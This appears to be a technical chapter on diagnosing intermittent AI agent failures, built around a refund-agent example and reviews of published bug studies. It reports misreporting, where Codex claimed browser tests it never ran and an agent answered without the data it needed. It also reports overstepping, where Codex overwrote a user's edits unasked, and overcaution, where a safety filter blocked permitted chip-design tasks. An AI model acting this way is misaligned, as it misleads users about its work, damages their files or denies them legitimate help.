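1. Exclude invalid runs. In six runs, the test payment system crashed before the agent used it. The other 200 runs contain the four failures, a rate of 2% with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 5.0%.
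2. Replay the raw outputs. In three of the failed runs, the model wrote a complete call with the amount 12. In the fourth, a lenient parser completed a call that had broken off in the middle of the amount. That failure has a different cause, and a stricter parser prevents it.
3. Resample the frozen step. The developer sends the prompt from one of the three other failed runs to the model 1,000 times, and 120 outputs contain the wrong amount. With the prompt from a successful run, only one does.
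4. Compare the prompts. All three failed runs include an old policy page that lists refunds in dollars. The harness retrieved this page in 25 of the 200 runs. A failure rate of 12% in one eighth of runs and 0.1% in the rest gives 1.6% overall, or about three failures in 200 runs, which matches the test.
5. Change one thing at a time in the failing prompt or its conditions, and compare the rates.

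| Change | Wrong amounts in 1,000 outputs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 10.1–14.2% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.8% | 1.1–2.8% |
| Idle server instead of a busy one | 11.7% | 9.9–13.8% |
| Strict parser, applied to the unchanged prompt's outputs | 12.0% | 10.1–14.2% |
| Argument renamed from `amount` to `amount_in_cents` | 0.2% | 0.1–0.7% |
| Old policy page removed | 0.1% | 0.0–0.6% |

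The server and the parser make no detectable difference. Lowering the temperature helps only because 1200 is already the more likely answer. Renaming the argument or removing the page almost eliminates the failure, so it comes from the instructions and the schema, even though it affects customers at random.

The developer should then confirm the repair in complete runs, which takes far more testing. By the formula for comparing two versions, about 70 calls per version are enough to distinguish a 12% failure rate from a 0.2% rate at the frozen step. Detecting the resulting drop in the failure rate of complete runs, from 1.6% to about 0.1%, takes about 640 runs per version.

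Adding up the effects of separate causes can be misleading. Removing the page lowers the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points and renaming the argument lowers it by 11.8, a total of almost twice the 12 points to explain. The failure needs both the dollar amounts on the page and the unclear argument name, so either change prevents it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) deals with the same problem, in pairs of steps that cause a failure only together, by dividing the credit with Shapley values. A change's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order of the changes. If both changes together bring the rate to zero, removing the page lowers it by 11.9 points when done first and 0.2 when done second, an average of about 6. Renaming the argument accounts for the other 6.

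### Finding the decisive step

In longer runs, the developer may not know which step to freeze. Shah's method keeps the steps before a chosen one and reruns the agent from there repeatedly to see how often it still fails. Redoing an early, irrelevant step can appear to help, because the agent then also redoes the later step that mattered. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new decision still significantly changes the result.

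In the mug example, a run from the beginning fails 1.6% of the time. A run that restarts after the harness has retrieved the old page fails 12% of the time, and one that restarts after the 12-cent refund always fails. Shah's rule would select the refund call, which was the last chance to avoid the failure, and miss the retrieval, which had already made the failure more than seven times as likely. Shah checked the method only on two artificial examples with known causes.

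Having a model read the trace and name the step takes less work, but the answers are often wrong. *Diagnosing with Insights* tested this on 303 traces with deliberately inserted failures. GPT-5.1 identified the exact step in about 3% of cases when it read the whole trace at once. A method that divided the trace into parts and checked for each type of failure separately reached about 31%. Pakhomov and Nijkamp raise a more basic objection: reading a finished trace can't distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely happened in the same run.

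### When a run is invalid

In *HWRE-BENCH*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had two agents work out what unfamiliar computer hardware does. They counted a run as valid if the grading program returned a score and no software error occurred. Of 148 runs, 101 were valid.

| Outcome | GPT-6.1-sol | DeepSeek-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 47 | 54 |
| Stopped by the provider's safety filter | 7 | 0 |
| Agent crash or overloaded provider | 14 | 5 |
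| Sandbox failure | 10 | 11 |

All seven refusals came from 44 runs in which GPT-6.1-sol had to find defects in a chip design. It succeeded in 19 of the 31 valid runs, or 61%. That rate would fall to 50% if the refusals counted as failures, and to 43% if all invalid runs did.

Zhou and colleagues exclude refusals, which makes sense because they want to measure ability, but a shop would have to count them. If the provider's filter blocked one complaint in six, those customers would get no refund, even if the model could have handled their cases. The filter is part of the system being tested if the tester is studying the shop's service rather than the model alone.

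The refusals even fit the working definition of a semantic Heisenbug, since the filter stopped some runs and not others with identical task text. It stopped none of the ten runs with an early version of the instructions and seven of the 34 with a later one. Zhou and colleagues warn that such differences can distort comparisons. This difference could easily be chance, because if seven refusals were spread at random over the 44 runs, none would fall among those ten about 14% of the time.

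Agent crashes are also hard to exclude when testing the harness, since it was the agent's own program that crashed. A sandbox failure normally has nothing to do with the agent, but an agent in an endless loop can fill the disk and crash the sandbox. Testers should therefore write the rule for invalid runs before seeing any results, and report how many runs they excluded for each reason. Some runs can still be graded after a failure. In one set of tests, the grading sandbox failed after the agent had finished, and Zhou and colleagues graded the saved work on another machine.

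### 255 bugs between model and harness

The July 2026 study by Chen and colleagues is the largest on failures that involve both the model and the harness. It covers "agent-reactive" bugs, which appear only when the model gives a particular response and the harness handles it badly. The study includes the Gemini-CLI and Codex loops described earlier.

Chen and colleagues collected all 32,373 issues from the public trackers of Codex, Gemini-CLI and two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. Keyword filters reduced these to 18,161 bug reports, of which 11,288 involved a call to a model. Only 3,037 of those 11,288 had enough discussion to analyse. Two of the researchers read these 3,037 reports and found 255 agent-reactive bugs, or 8.4%. Like the other counts of bug reports, this share doesn't measure how often agents fail.

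The study classifies each bug by its symptom and by the model behaviour that triggered it.

| Symptom | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 108 | Codex described tests in a web browser that it had never run |
| Crash | 71 | LangChain stopped because a model replied in ordinary conversation instead of the required format |
| Visible error in the output | 34 | CrewAI showed the user a raw Python error after the model left out an argument |
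| Retry loop | 33 | Gemini-CLI kept repeating an edit that could not succeed |
| Hang | 9 | Codex waited forever after a command timed out, because a process that the command had started was still running |

The most common triggers were ignored instructions (67 bugs), unexpected tool arguments (62) and messages in the wrong format (49). Ignored instructions led to a silent error in 54 of 67 cases, because the model's text was otherwise valid. The effect of unexpected arguments depended on the harness. LangChain usually crashed, CrewAI usually showed an error, and Gemini-CLI most often entered a retry loop. A symptom alone is therefore weak evidence of what the model did.

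In 168 of the 255 cases, users proposed a change to the harness or complained about it. Developers accepted a change to the harness in 62 cases, blamed the model in 39, and took no clear position or didn't respond in the other 154. Users wrote code for 114 repairs, of which developers accepted 43.

In one case, Codex overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking. The user suggested that the harness check the file's version before each edit. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". Only 19 cases involved direct disagreement of this kind, and ten of them concerned ignored instructions. Users may prefer fixes to the harness partly because anyone can propose a change to public code, but only the provider can retrain the model. Chen and colleagues recommend saving the model output that triggered a bug, so that developers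 can test a repair to the harness without waiting for the model to repeat the mistake.

### What the published classifications leave out

In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) studied 385 faults sampled from 13,602 issues and code changes in 40 projects. They describe 34 types of fault in four groups. Infrastructure, such as incompatible software packages, is the largest group with 155 faults, followed by reasoning and control with 86, context and memory with 67, and tools with 62. (These counts add up to 370, not 385.) Of the 145 developers they surveyed, 84% said the classification covered the faults they had encountered, but some wanted it to include semantic failures.

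Intermittent failures are probably rarer in their sample than in practice. Before sampling, they used GPT-4.1 to remove irrelevant reports, and they counted irreproducible issues as irrelevant. A failure that happens in one run out of fifty often looks irreproducible to a developer who tries it twice.

*When Agents Fail*, by Islam and colleagues, has a similar bias. Its GitHub cases come from closed issues and from code changes marked as fixes, which favours bugs that somebody managed to solve. *Diagnosing with Insights*, from September 2026, classifies traces instead of bug reports. It has ten types of failure in three groups:

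- Reasoning: wrong context, missing context, overlooked context and ignored instructions.
- Control flow: repeating steps, stopping too early and not stopping.
- Action: a tool call that contradicts the agent's reasoning, an incorrect call and an error during execution.

| Study | What it records for each failure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Symptom, triggering behaviour, and the repairs that users and developers favoured | Failure rate, and experiments to confirm the cause |
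| Islam and colleagues | Bug type, root cause, effect and faulty component | Failure rate, and many bugs that nobody solved |
| Shah and colleagues | Fault type, symptom and root cause | Failure rate, and irreproducible reports |
| *Diagnosing with Insights* | Type of failure and decisive step | Failure rate, faults in serving, and harm to the user |

None of the four classifications records how often a failure recurs under fixed conditions. Some also mix different kinds of information in one list. *Diagnosing with Insights* lists repeated steps, which are a symptom, alongside missing context, which is a possible cause of that symptom. Chen and colleagues include "immature harness interface" among their eight model behaviours, although it describes the harness.

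### A combined classification

The following classification is a synthesis of these studies and the measurements described earlier, and not an established standard. It keeps five kinds of information separate:

- Symptom: what went wrong, such as a format violation, a schema misreading, a text loop or an action loop.
- Origin: the model, the instructions or schema, the harness, serving, or the environment. A failure can have more than one.
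- Recurrence: the measured failure rate, its interval, and the conditions of the test.
- Visibility: whether the user, the harness or nobody notices the failure when it happens.
- Consequence: what the failure costs.

The table applies it to the invented refund failure and to three real cases from earlier sections.

| | 12-cent refund | Granite 4 Small's missing brace | Gemini-CLI's repeated edit | Claude's token-selection bug |
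|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Schema misreading | Format violation | Action loop | Strange words in the output |
| Origin | Instructions and schema | Probably the model | Model and harness | Serving |
| Recurrence | 12% of calls (10–14%) with one frozen prompt at temperature 1 | 1 of 30 runs (0.6–17%) at temperature 0.4, with details that varied between runs | Not measured | Not published; occurred only with certain batch sizes |
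| Visibility | Nobody notices | The harness reports an error | The user sees repeated errors | Customers see odd text but no error |
| Consequence | The customer loses $11.88 | The task fails | Wasted time and money | Poor answers |

Only the invented case has a complete entry, because nobody has published the necessary tests for the others. "Probably the model" means that the brace was missing from Granite's output and that nobody has checked whether a different prompt would have prevented the omission.

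The cause of a second Codex bug from Chen and colleagues' study is unclear. The agent had edited several files when its context became too long, and the harness replaced the context with a short summary. The summary left out the edits, so the agent made a new plan as if it had just started. If a model wrote the summary, it may have omitted the edits by chance. The instructions for the summary may not have required a list of edits. The fault may also lie in the harness, which discarded the full record without checking the summary against it.

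A developer with the original context could generate the summary 200 times. If nearly all versions left out the edits, the instructions would be the most likely cause. If only a few did, clearer instructions might still reduce the number, but the developer would have to test that separately. Even then, people could disagree about the origin, because a harness that kept its own list of edited files would prevent the failure in every case. For now, the correct entry for the failure's origin is "unknown".

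### Whether a failure is "just sampling"

Developers sometimes dismiss an intermittent failure as an unlucky draw, and they may be right. *LLM debugging starts with retry-versus-rewrite triage*, a short online note, suggests running the same input several times to see whether the failure is intermittent, which points to sampling, or consistent, which points to unclear instructions. If the instructions are good and the model occasionally makes a mistake, retrying may be better than rewriting them, because a rewrite can exclude useful answers without solving the problem.

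This test would give the wrong answer for the refund agent. With the old policy page in its context, the agent pays the right amount 88% of the time, so the failure looks like bad luck, but a clearer argument name almost eliminates it. According to the note, the two causes can overlap, and changing the temperature may make a failure consistent or intermittent.

Random variation can also make a useless repair look effective, because the next run may well succeed anyway. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed, so the original successes had depended heavily on luck. When they reran the 536 failed tasks up to three times, 6.9% succeeded. Asking the agents to reflect on their mistakes or giving them criticism did not raise the success rate any further. In one of the successes, the agents still hadn't found the data on snow in Chicago, so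 they based their answer on general weather patterns, and it was accepted.

Luan and colleagues repaired 20% of failures in one attempt by restarting from a suspicious step with a targeted instruction. Restarting from a random step without such an instruction repaired 3.7%. The comparison doesn't show how much the instruction contributed, because they did not also restart from the suspicious step without it. *ReplayRCA* (2026) includes this kind of control. It restores the state before a step, then lets the agent continue several times from a replacement action and several times from its original one.

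A developer can reasonably call a failure chance variation after measuring its rate and finding that changes to the instructions, schema, harness and serving don't lower it. This conclusion is provisional, because there is always another wording to try. If the rate is one in a million, though, the search may not be worth the effort. The shop can still limit the damage by having a person confirm any refund that doesn't match the price of an item in the order.
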